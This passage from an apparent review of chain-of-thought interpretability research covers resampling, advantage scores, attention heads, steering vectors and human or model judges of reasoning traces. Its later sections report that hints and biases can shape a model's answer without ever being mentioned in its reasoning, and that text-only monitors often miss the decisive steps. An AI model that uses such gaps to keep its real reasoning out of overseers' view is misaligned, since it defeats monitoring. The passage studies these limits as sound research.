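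The difference is smaller in the text just after the insertion. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect there 24.5% of the time, versus 11.4% for resampled ones, but the two kinds changed the plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%). The same inserted sentence can also lead to different outcomes. After one passage about Kyle's passcode, the model wrote that its idea was speculative. In one continuation this changed nothing, and in another the model switched to a new plan, so a single continuation would have been misleading about that sentence's influence.

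The pattern partly reversed in mathematics, where resampled sentences had no visible effect 32.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Their objection to handwritten edits therefore applies more to decisions like blackmail than to altered sums in a mathematics trace.

### Advantage and lasting changes

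KL divergence measures how much the answers changed but not whether they improved. In the invented example, a sentence has a divergence of 0.75 whether it raises accuracy from 40% to 90% or lowers it from 60% to 10%. The divergence can also be large when accuracy doesn't change. If 40% of rollouts are right both times, but one wrong answer falls from 50% to 10% and another rises from 10% to 50%, the divergence is about 0.64.

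Du and colleagues use advantage instead, a measure from reinforcement learning. They first choose an outcome, such as reaching the right answer. The value $V(s)$ is the probability of that outcome when the model continues from the text $s$, and the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the probability after adding the step $a$. The advantage is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In the invented example, the first sentence has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the one that lowers accuracy has an advantage of −0.5. Du and colleagues mostly use the trace's own final answer as the outcome, so they can also analyse traces that end in a wrong answer. In one geometry trace, a step that found a sign error raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

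Most changes are much smaller and hard to separate from noise. With 50 rollouts at each point, a comparison of two neighbouring points can reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more when the probability is near one half. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each point. Du and colleagues get around this by looking for lasting changes, which lets them combine rollouts from many neighbouring steps:

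1. An algorithm divides the trace into stretches where the value stays roughly constant. They set it so that it finds a false boundary in at most 2% of simulated traces with no real change.
2. They keep a boundary only if there is at least a 95% probability that the true change is larger than 0.1.
3. They discard it if the change can't be tied to a single step.

They call a step consequential if it passes. The procedure found 17,310 boundaries and kept 7,563, with a median change of about 0.31. When they split the rollouts in half and used one half to find consequential steps, 97–99% of those steps also passed in the other half. Of the steps chosen by ordinary step-by-step significance tests, only 10–36% passed again.

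The test works less well for gradual changes. In simulations where the value rose steadily over ten steps, it wrongly attributed the rise to a single step 67% of the time. Up to 13% of the traces Qwen3 wrote in thinking mode, its long-reasoning mode, showed signs of gradual change.

Consequential steps made up only about 2% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote with thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on, which is one or two in a thinking trace of 300 steps. These figures are probably too low, because the test discards more than half of the boundaries it finds, including some real changes that it can't place exactly.

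### What thinking mode changes

Du and colleagues also tracked how the chance of a right answer changes over a whole response. They call a response "high throughout" if, from the first step on, its rollouts are always clearly more likely than not to end correctly. For Qwen3-1.7B, turning on thinking mode raised the share of such responses from 24% to 61%. With thinking mode off, increasing the model's size from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the share from 25% to 39%.

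Excluding the longest traces can't account for all of the increase from thinking mode. Even if none of the excluded 19% were high throughout, the share of traces that were would still be about 49%.

They conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". That seems too strong, because the value at the first step is the probability that the model will answer correctly after writing the rest of the trace. A model that reliably solves a problem in 200 steps has a high value at step one, even if it would fail when forced to answer there. The result shows that the outcome was predictable from the start, but not that the model already had the answer or that the later reasoning was unnecessary.

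With thinking mode on, 59% of wrong answers became likely gradually, 24% became likely through one large jump, and 12.4% were likely from the first step. With it off, large jumps were more common than gradual changes, and only 1–3% of wrong answers were likely from the start.

### Why the studies rank steps differently

Du and colleagues sorted consequential steps by type, and their results only partly matched those of Bogdan and colleagues. In correct responses, the types most often consequential were calculations and uncertainty management with thinking mode on, and uncertainty management and self-checking with it off. In wrong responses, stating the final answer was most often consequential in both modes.

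| | Bogdan and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B; thinking mode on for 1.7B only |
| Step | Sentence | Text between blank lines |
| Problems | Ten from MATH, solved 25–75% of the time | 30 from each of six test sets; three sets in thinking mode |
| Rollouts per step | 100 | 50 |
| Measure | Average KL divergence, without paraphrases | Share of steps with a lasting change above 0.1 |
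| Highest types | Planning, uncertainty management | Calculation and uncertainty management (thinking on, correct responses) |

Both studies place uncertainty management near the top and differ mainly on planning and calculation. Part of that difference comes from the choice of problems. In thinking mode, uncertainty management ranked first on both AIME sets. Calculation ranked first on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, so averaging the three sets moves it up the ranking.

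This makes sense if a grade-school problem has one obvious method and the main risk is an arithmetic error. Model size could add to the effect, because a 1.7-billion-parameter model is more likely to make such errors than a 14-billion-parameter one. The choice of method may matter more for the larger model on problems it solves about half the time.

How the researchers divide a trace could also matter. In the first study, a sentence that announces a plan gets its own label. In the second, the plan and the start of the calculation count as one step if no blank line separates them, and the judge may label that step as a calculation.

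The measures also count different changes. A plan that moves a model from one wrong answer to another raises the KL divergence but may not change the probability of the original answer. An average also gives extra weight to a few very influential sentences, whereas a share counts a change of 0.15 the same as a change of 0.8. These explanations are all plausible, but no one has applied both measures to the same traces, so it isn't clear which matters most.

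### The limits of resampling

The main experiment by Bogdan and colleagues required about 288,000 rollouts for only 20 traces. Macar and colleagues say that the main limitation of their method is the computation it requires, and that it is currently better suited to analyzing traces afterward than to monitoring a model as it runs.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT. It removes one sentence or other unit at a time, leaves the rest of the text as it is, and measures how likely the model would be to write each later unit. It then fits a simple equation for each unit $y_t$:

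$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau)$$

Here $x_s$ is a part of the question, $y_\tau$ is an earlier part of the output, and $I$ is 1 if the corresponding part is present and 0 if it is removed. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much each part supports $y_t$. The model reads the text only once for each removed part, so a trace of 144 sentences needs roughly 150 readings instead of 14,400 rollouts.

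This shows how the sentences in one trace depend on each other, but not what the model would have done instead. If the method removed sentence 13 from the base-16 trace and left the decimal conversion in place, 19 bits would probably still be a very likely answer. Sentence 13 mattered because it led the model to try the conversion, and detecting that effect requires letting the model write a different continuation.

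Resampling also shows little when the answer is nearly certain. Bogdan and colleagues left out the part of each trace where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. Du and colleagues found fewer responses with a consequential step on easier test sets. The method works best on problems that a model gets right only some of the time, so its results may not describe how the model handles those it finds easy.

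A necessary step can also have an advantage of almost zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out a long true-or-false expression. The answer depends on the result of each part, but if the model always writes those results correctly, none of them changes the probability of the right answer.

They also derive a formula that shows how large this effect can be. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model writes step $a$ at that point, and let $A_{\text{LOO}}$ be the advantage of writing $a$ compared with writing anything else. Then:

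$$A(s,a) = (1 - \pi)\,A_{\text{LOO}}(s,a)$$

In the invented example, the model repeats the sentence's meaning 20% of the time, so $\pi$ is 0.2 if paraphrases count as the same step. The advantage of 0.5 then corresponds to an $A_{\text{LOO}}$ of 0.625, the difference between 90% and 27.5%.

Suppose the model writes a step 95% of the time and always fails without it. $A_{\text{LOO}}$ can be as high as 1, but the advantage can't exceed 0.05, so the step can't meet the 0.1 threshold for being consequential. Many routine calculations may be like this. Forced answers and deletions can detect such steps, so they are worth keeping alongside resampling.

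## What happens inside the model at influential steps?

Resampling can show that a sentence changed the answer, but not how the model used that sentence when it wrote the later text. To find out, researchers look at the numbers the model computes while it processes a trace.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, a long list of numbers that carries information about the token and the text before it. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and draws most on the tokens with the largest weights. The distilled R1 that wrote the base-16 trace has 48 layers with 40 heads each, 1,920 in total.

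Activations carry some information about what a sentence does. Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each sentence's label from its average last-layer activation, with an average F1 score of 0.71 across categories. But the last layer comes just before the model produces its next word, so the classifier may be relying on words such as "Wait" rather than on a deeper representation of the sentence's function.

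### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

If a sentence matters to the rest of a trace, later sentences may attend to it heavily. For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then scored each sentence by the average attention it gets from sentences at least four positions later.

Some heads spread their attention fairly evenly, while others concentrate it on a handful of sentences. Kurtosis separates the two kinds. For $n$ sentences with scores $x_i$, mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, it is:

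$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{x_i - \bar x}{s} \right)^4$$

The fourth power makes extreme scores dominate. If one sentence in 100 gets a high score and the other 99 get the same low score, the kurtosis is 98. If half the sentences get the high score and half get the low one, the kurtosis is 1.

Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. To check that these are the same heads across problems, they calculated every head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.67. The top 16 heads also tend to have high scores for the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. But the correlation is already 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of this overlap isn't specific to receiver heads.

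Receiver heads attend most to sentences that plan, manage uncertainty or check the model's own work, and very little to calculations. The order was similar in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but the researchers averaged over 64 heads there instead of 16 because this made the differences clearer, so the replication is slightly weaker evidence. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the method to the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 and also finds that many high-scoring sentences plan or reflect.

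Self-checks are an exception because they had low counterfactual importance. The model could attend heavily to a check later without the check changing the answer, if it only confirmed a result. More generally, attention predicts influence only weakly. The rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its effect on later sentences, measured by resampling, averaged 0.22. It was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so the link is probably real.

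A sentence's position also affects its score, in two opposing ways. Late in a trace, more sentences share the same total weight, which lowers their scores. But tokens attend more to recent text, and a late sentence has only nearby sentences after it, which raises its score. These effects may not cancel out. In exploratory checks, Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position undermined their results, but they corrected for it only by leaving out the nearest sentences. Plans, calculations and checks tend to occur in different parts of a trace, so position could account for some of the differences between them.

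They also tested whether receiver heads affect the model's accuracy by switching them off on 32 MATH problems. As a control, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers. The intact model's accuracy was 64.1%, and switching off 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 256 heads off, accuracy was 48.8% without the receiver heads and 52.7% without the control heads, a gap well within the margin of error. With 512 off, accuracy was 27.7% and 37.3%, respectively, a statistically significant gap.

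Receiver heads seem to matter more than other heads. But 512 is over a quarter of the model's heads, and removing that many ordinary heads lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. With so much damage, it's hard to tie the extra loss from removing receiver heads to the model's use of particular sentences.

### Hiding one sentence from the rest

Attention weights show where a head draws information from, but not whether that information affects the model's predictions. Attention suppression tests for this effect. Bogdan and colleagues block all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, while keeping the text of the trace the same. At each later token, they measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. They then average the logarithm of this divergence over the tokens in each later sentence, which gives a score for every pair of sentences.

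In the base-16 trace, they point to five pairs with high scores:

| Hidden sentence | Later sentence affected |
|---|---|
| 12: a leading zero might affect the count | 43: the new method gives 19 bits |
| 43: the new method gives 19 bits | 65: why is there a difference? |
| 12: a leading zero might affect the count | 66: leading zeros do not count |
| 32: the sum comes to 419,430 | 46: check the calculations again |
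| 32: the sum comes to 419,430 | 59: the result seems correct |

The first three links follow the correction of the 20-bit answer, and the last two follow the recheck of the decimal conversion. The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 also supports the debatable arrow between them in the map of this trace, since it suggests that the explanation drew on the earlier worry as well as the conflict between the two answers.

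However, the transcript's 74 sentences form 2,701 pairs, and a reader could probably make sense of many of them, so these five illustrate the method but don't test it. None of the five includes sentence 13, and suppression, like AttriCoT, can't show what the model would have written without that sentence.

A better test is to compare the scores with those from resampling. The two were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and counts indirect effects, where one sentence influences another through the text between them. Both factors would lower the correlation even if the two methods worked well, but the methods still often differ on which links are strong.

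Suppression also makes the model process text with one sentence hidden, which it never had to do during training, so its predictions may change for reasons unrelated to what the sentence means. Resampling avoids this problem because the model always continues from ordinary text. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use the agreement with resampling to support their scores, but with a correlation of 0.20, the scores could still be substantially distorted.

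### A direction for backtracking

Instead of blocking information, researchers can add some. A steering vector is a list of numbers that they add to a model's activations as it writes, in order to make a behaviour more or less common. Venhoff and colleagues computed one for backtracking in three distilled R1 models:

1. They had the models write reasoning traces for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o marked the passages that backtrack.
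2. They collected the activations at the start of each passage, including the token just before it, where the change of direction begins.
3. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.

The result is a difference of means:

$$\mathbf{u} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{backtracking}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{all}}$$

If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for backtracking and (3, 2) overall, the vector would be the difference between these averages, (2, 0). Steering would then change only the first number.

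Every layer gives a different vector. Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much adding each vector would change the model's next-token predictions, and chose the layer with the largest estimated effect. They skipped early layers where the vectors mainly reflected particular words. They ended up with layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and layer 12 in the Llama model.

On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the models backtrack more and subtracting it made them backtrack less. This is good evidence that the vector affects backtracking, at least as GPT-4o labels it. The test measured only how much of the text showed backtracking, so it doesn't show whether the answers improved. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty also point in moderately similar directions, so the two behaviours overlap inside the model as well as in the labelling schemes.

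In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the distilled Llama model's activations just before the word "wait". They broke the activations into 32,768 simpler features and estimated how much each one raised or lowered the probability of "wait" as the next token. Strengthening the features that raised it often just made the model repeat "wait". Strengthening some of the features that lowered it had other effects. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, one made the model return to its initial approach, and another made it write "I don't know" repeatedly.

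They then strengthened four features, one at a time, on 100 MATH-500 problems. All four made the solutions longer, by a median of 21% to 45%. Three left accuracy within three points of the original 81%, and the fourth lowered it to 61%. Making the model write more of this kind of text didn't noticeably improve its accuracy.

### What training adds

The distilled models started as base models, which learn only to predict text. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the base model already contains the backtracking direction. They ran the same traces through R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a steering vector from each model's activations. The vectors worked best when computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

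The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and were about equally effective at making the reasoning model backtrack. Neither made the base model backtrack. So the base model has a similar direction, but only the reasoning model backtracks in response to it. Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed an existing representation instead of building the whole behaviour from scratch.

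A base model could use such a direction even if it doesn't backtrack itself. It learns to predict text written by people, and detecting signs that a writer is about to change their mind would help it do that. Ward and colleagues show that the direction does more than make "wait" more likely as the next word, but they don't establish what it represents.

The experiment measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", which is less reliable under strong steering. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences flagged by keyword as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest strength checked. Random noise also produced some extra "waits", though far fewer than the vector did. The direction is sometimes active when the model doesn't backtrack and inactive when it does, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

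The result comes from one distilled model, and other training methods may work differently. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared distillation with reinforcement learning by trying to turn base models into reasoning models through steering alone. The base model writes the text, and the reasoning model reads along. Wherever the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine which of 5 to 15 behaviours to trigger, and the researchers add the matching vector to the base model. They then calculate how much of the accuracy gap this closes:

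$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

Three of the reasoning models in the study come from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base. On MATH-500, their results were:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
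| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for the four distilled models, but the figures in its results table average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation also teaches it new ones. But they note that their method may just be worse at finding the right vectors for distilled models.

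The steered model also gets continuous help from the reasoning model, which influences where and how to steer. The choice of behaviour matters a lot. When the researchers picked behaviours at random for two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. So a high recovery doesn't mean the base model could reason this well by itself.

Steering recovered essentially nothing for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model that Ward and colleagues studied. This is compatible with their finding, since their vectors didn't make its base model backtrack either. Still, "repurposing" seems too modest a word for what distillation did to this model, because the base model had a related representation but apparently needed training to act on it.

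Evidence from attention is also mixed. Bogdan and colleagues compared reasoning models with their base models on the same traces. In the Qwen reasoning model, the sentences that receiver heads attended to most got 1.8 times as much attention as in the base model. They found no difference for Llama.

### Confidence after a candidate answer

A model that has just written a candidate answer can stop or keep going. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied this choice in three 32-billion-parameter models. They counted how often the next word was "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or another word that often begins backtracking:

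| Candidate answers | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-trace, all five test sets | 60.6% | 52.2% | 61.8% |
| Mid-trace, AIME 2026 | 76.9% | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Mid-trace, GSM8K | 40.6% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Final, all five test sets | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

The contrast between mid-trace and final answers comes partly from the definition of a final answer. A candidate counts as final only if no other follows it, and a "Wait" usually leads to another. The difference between AIME and GSM8K is more informative, because models reconsider more often on the harder AIME problems, as they would if doubt were the cause.

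To look for that doubt inside the models, Cheng and colleagues followed each candidate answer with a sentence asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They then subtracted the average activation for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence ones to get a confidence direction.

Steering along the confidence direction at the end of a candidate answer changed how likely the model was to backtrack. Lowering confidence raised the probability of a backtracking word by 36 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. A direction computed from the difference between final and mid-trace answers had effects of similar size on backtracking, but it barely changed the confidence ratings. The two directions are almost unrelated, with an average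 cosine similarity of 0.03 around the layers that mattered most, so the confidence direction doesn't just control whether the model writes "Wait".

It could still measure position, because models tend to give higher ratings later in a trace. When Cheng and colleagues recomputed it from high- and low-confidence answers at similar positions, it kept about 89% of its effect on backtracking.

They also compared steering with editing the text. Replacing a candidate answer with a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is X" hardly changed the chance that the next word would be a backtracking word such as "Wait". Adding the confident sentence after the original lowered that chance by 3 to 31 points, while steering lowered it by 48 to 71 points. But the added sentence was better than steering at getting the model to finish within the next 128 tokens. A model can keep reasoning without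 writing "Wait", so the next word is only a rough measure of whether it has committed to an answer.

When the researchers kept steering after a mid-trace answer, steering towards more confidence shortened the rest of the trace by an average of 1,323 tokens and steering towards less confidence lengthened it by 2,511, with little change in accuracy. Steering towards confidence from the first token shortened responses by 8% to 20%, but Olmo's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. The drop is about six attempts out of 120, so it may be partly chance, but raising confidence before a model has worked out its approach could plausibly do harm.

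These experiments show that confidence can control backtracking, but it's less clear how much it normally does. In the single-word tests, the vectors that Cheng and colleagues added were about as large as the activations. Without steering, the models' stated confidence correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether an answer was final, and hardly at all when the answer was wrong. Activity along the confidence direction correlated more strongly with finality in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64), but not at all in the distilled R1. In all three models, though, this activity tracked the probability of a backtracking word.

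Scalena and colleagues could also tell from a model's activations, with high accuracy, how far it had got in forming its answer. But a model can stop without being confident. Cheng and colleagues noticed traces that ended with the model writing that it had spent long enough on the problem and would go with the answer it had.

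## Can a reader tell from the text which steps matter?

Du and colleagues compare two steps from one long geometry trace. Step 220 begins "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup." Step 305 reads "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." Step 220 did not change the probability of the model's final answer, but step 305, where the model found a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

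Du and colleagues write that the two steps look equally important from the text alone. That slightly understates what a reader can tell, since step 305 names a specific suspect and step 220 doesn't. But models also suspect specific things that turn out to be fine, so someone looking for the decisive step among more than 300 would have little to go on. Most people who check a trace have only the text, because they read it or have a judge model read it without resampling anything.

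### Predicting influence from the text

Du and colleagues tested how well models can estimate a step's influence by reading. They gave judge models the problem, its correct answer, the whole response and one step, and asked them to estimate the step's advantage, which is how much it changes the probability of the final answer. The four judges were Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Du and colleagues also fine-tuned these models on rollout results and called the fine-tuned versions critics. The main results are for responses by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off. Both judges and critics could see how each response ended, which a monitor reading along as the model writes could not.

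Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a judge that dismissed every step would be right 98% of the time. Accuracy is useless for events this rare. Du and colleagues use two other measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{consequential steps flagged}}{\text{all steps flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{consequential steps flagged}}{\text{all consequential steps}}$$

Flagging more steps usually raises a judge's recall but lowers its precision. The area under the precision–recall curve summarizes this tradeoff across all flagging thresholds in one score. Random flagging scores about 0.02 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

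A score of 1 isn't realistic, because the labels come from 50 rollouts per step and contain sampling error. To estimate a realistic maximum, Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half and tested how well estimates from one half predicted labels from the other. The score was about 0.6, which they call the noise ceiling. Scores can exceed this ceiling, because estimates from half the rollouts predict the labels less well than the true probabilities would. In one test on Qwen3-8B's responses, the largest critics' top picks scored slightly above it.

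The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about three times chance but only a ninth of the ceiling. The smallest judge scored at chance. Scores rose with size, so a frontier model might well do better, but it would need a much higher score to reach the ceiling. The wording of the request also affected scores. When Du and colleagues asked judges for the probability of the final answer at each step and subtracted neighbouring estimates, judges of every size scored at chance.

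Training helped a lot, mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer:

| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' area under the curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for the area | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Critics' precision on their top 0.5% of steps | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Noise ceiling for that precision | about 0.61 | 0.72 |

The critics reached about half the ceiling on wrong answers and 10–20% of it on right ones. Of the five steps a critic ranks highest out of 1,000, about three are consequential when the answers are wrong, and fewer than one when they are right.

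Du and colleagues caution that wrong responses may contain an easy cue, because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, and a critic can recognise that step without understanding the reasoning. Consistent with this, the critics no longer did better on wrong responses, relative to chance, when the target was the change in the probability of the correct answer rather than of the answer the response gave. The two targets are identical for responses that end correctly, so the difference must come from the wrong ones. A step that states a wrong answer makes that answer far more likely, but it may barely change the probability of the correct answer if that was already low. Rescoring the critics without answer-stating steps would show how much they relied on them.

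The critics did worse on long reasoning. With thinking mode on, where consequential steps are even rarer, they scored 0.04 to 0.07 against a ceiling of about 0.3. They had only AIME problems to learn from, which may explain some of the drop.

Judges can also overlook missing steps. In *C2-Faith* (2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini rated the completeness of reasoning chains after some of the middle steps had been removed. All three rated the incomplete chains too highly. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which could see the removed steps, so the comparison isn't independent of the judges.

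### People do little better than chance

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested human readers on traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for grade-school mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on it.

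Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question marked four sentences, exactly one of which had influenced a later sentence, and showed how that later sentence would begin without it. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best score was 48%. The most popular choice was right on only 40% of the questions, so pooling readers' answers didn't help much.

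In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to pick the earlier sentence that influenced the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model starts to plan instead. An obvious but wrong guess is the earlier sentence that restates the distance.

The example also shows a weakness in the test. The distance is in the problem, so the model can still read it after the restatement is deleted, and it might still have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later. People's low scores show that they can't predict which sentence comes next after a deletion. Levy and colleagues interpret the scores as evidence of a broader failure, that people misunderstand how the model solved the problem. The average also combines very different results, 38% on R1's traces and 21% (below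 chance) on Qwen3's.

### Links in the text and links in the model

If a model uses its text the way a reader does, each step should depend most on the earlier steps it appears to build on. Lee and colleagues tested this by comparing the links in their ReasoningFlow graphs with attention-suppression scores, which measure how much hiding one step affects a later one.

The scores identified linked pairs of steps better than chance for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on AIME and graduate-level science questions. But they did no better than a rule that ignores the content and links each step to the nearest few before it. Most links in a trace are between nearby steps, and nearby text tends to affect a model's predictions most, so distance could account for most of the agreement.

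The suppression scores may be at fault. They agreed only weakly with resampling in Bogdan and colleagues' traces. They also average over every token in a step, so a sentence could score highly because a later one reuses its wording or notation, even if the argument doesn't depend on the earlier sentence.

Or the graphs may be wrong, since Gemini models generated nearly all of them and were much less reliable on links than on step types. Lee and colleagues checked 30 pairs that had extremely high suppression scores but no link in the graph. The graph was wrong in 23% of them. In the other 77%, the two steps had only a distant connection in the text or none. This check can find missing links but not false ones, and the 77% figure combines pairs that have no connection with pairs that have a distant one, which is a much milder mismatch.

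Lee and colleagues favour a third explanation, that both maps are roughly right but describe different things. A result can follow logically from one sentence while the model draws on another to write it. In the base-16 trace, for instance, hiding the sentence about the worry over leading zeros affected the later statement that the new method gives 19 bits, even though that number comes from the decimal conversion.

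This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it while both maps have such large errors. A better test would compare linked and unlinked pairs that are the same distance apart and also use resampling scores. The human study can't settle it either, since deleting a sentence also leaves the model with text it might never have written.

### Influences that the text leaves out

A reader also can't assess an influence the model never mentions. To study this kind of influence, Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions where the hint made the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each, they chose a trace that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint.

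They then copied the start of each trace into a prompt that had the same question but no hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this, adding one more sentence of the trace each time. Any remaining effect of the hint had to come through the copied text. The share of continuations giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the copied text grew longer, with no single sentence responsible for most of the rise. Some rise is inevitable, because the last sentences of a trace tend to contain the answer, but the rise began well before those sentences.

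Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and each makes the hinted answer a little more likely. In their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Someone reading a single trace can't tell where the model would have written "Wait" without the hint.

They found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B assessed résumés for an IT job that were identical except for the candidate's name, and its traces almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender. But differences in the kinds of sentence that appeared, such as remarks that the candidate was overqualified, accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. The regression behind this figure was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The result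 suggests that much of the bias affected decisions through reasons that looked ordinary.

Du and colleagues tested an influence that the model was free to mention. They chose 100 online posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly and readers strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, judged each post twice, once with an added sentence saying that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. The model judged the author not in the wrong 37% of the time without that sentence and 95% of the time with it.

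The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, although the responses were nearly as long (an average of 16.4 steps with the cue and 18.9 without). The share also fell on posts where the model would have sided with the author anyway, so the model changing its verdict doesn't fully explain the drop.

In the printed example, the model weighs the author's intentions and a friend's advice at length. Near the end it notes the expert's view and concludes that the author was not in the wrong. Nearly all the rollouts reached that verdict from the first step onward, so the late sentence about the expert changed almost nothing, though a reader might take it as the turning point. A test that checks only whether the model mentions the cue would pass this response.

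The two experiments seem to disagree about whether a hint works gradually or all at once, largely because they measured different things. Macar and colleagues removed the hint from the prompt, so they measured how much influence the text had built up by each point. Du and colleagues left the hint in, so every rollout could respond to it directly and the text added little. A model could be strongly influenced by a hint from the start and still write reasoning that would sway a model that never saw the hint.

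### What the text still contains

The text can still affect the answer. The transplanted traces changed the unhinted model's answers even though they left out the reason for the bias. As Macar and colleagues point out, text can influence an answer without explaining the computation that produced it. Some of the model's comments on its own steps are also informative. Lee and colleagues found that steps a model expresses doubt about are wrong more often than steps it approves of.

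A trained reader can also find information that an ordinary one misses. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained copies of a reasoning model to make two predictions from a single trace. One was how often the model would repeat its answer if run again. The other was how much its answer would change if a given part of the prompt were missing. For Qwen3.5-2B, the predictions had these rank correlations with the measured behaviour:

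| Reader | Repeating the answer | Effect of removing part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

The paper concludes that both predictions depend on information in the reasoning itself, but its comparison supports this only for repeated answers. For another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, removing the reasoning from the forecaster's input lowered the correlation for repeated answers from 0.568 to 0.316. For removed parts of the prompt, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so that forecaster did almost as well with just the prompt and the answer.

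Ordinary reading also worked fairly well when the reader knew what to look for. In another test, the readers saw a prompt with an explicit hint and predicted whether the model would have answered differently without it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a correlation of 0.768, while the two trained forecasters reached 0.732 and 0.800. The readers were judging a whole response, which may be easier than finding the step that decided it.

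### What this means for monitoring

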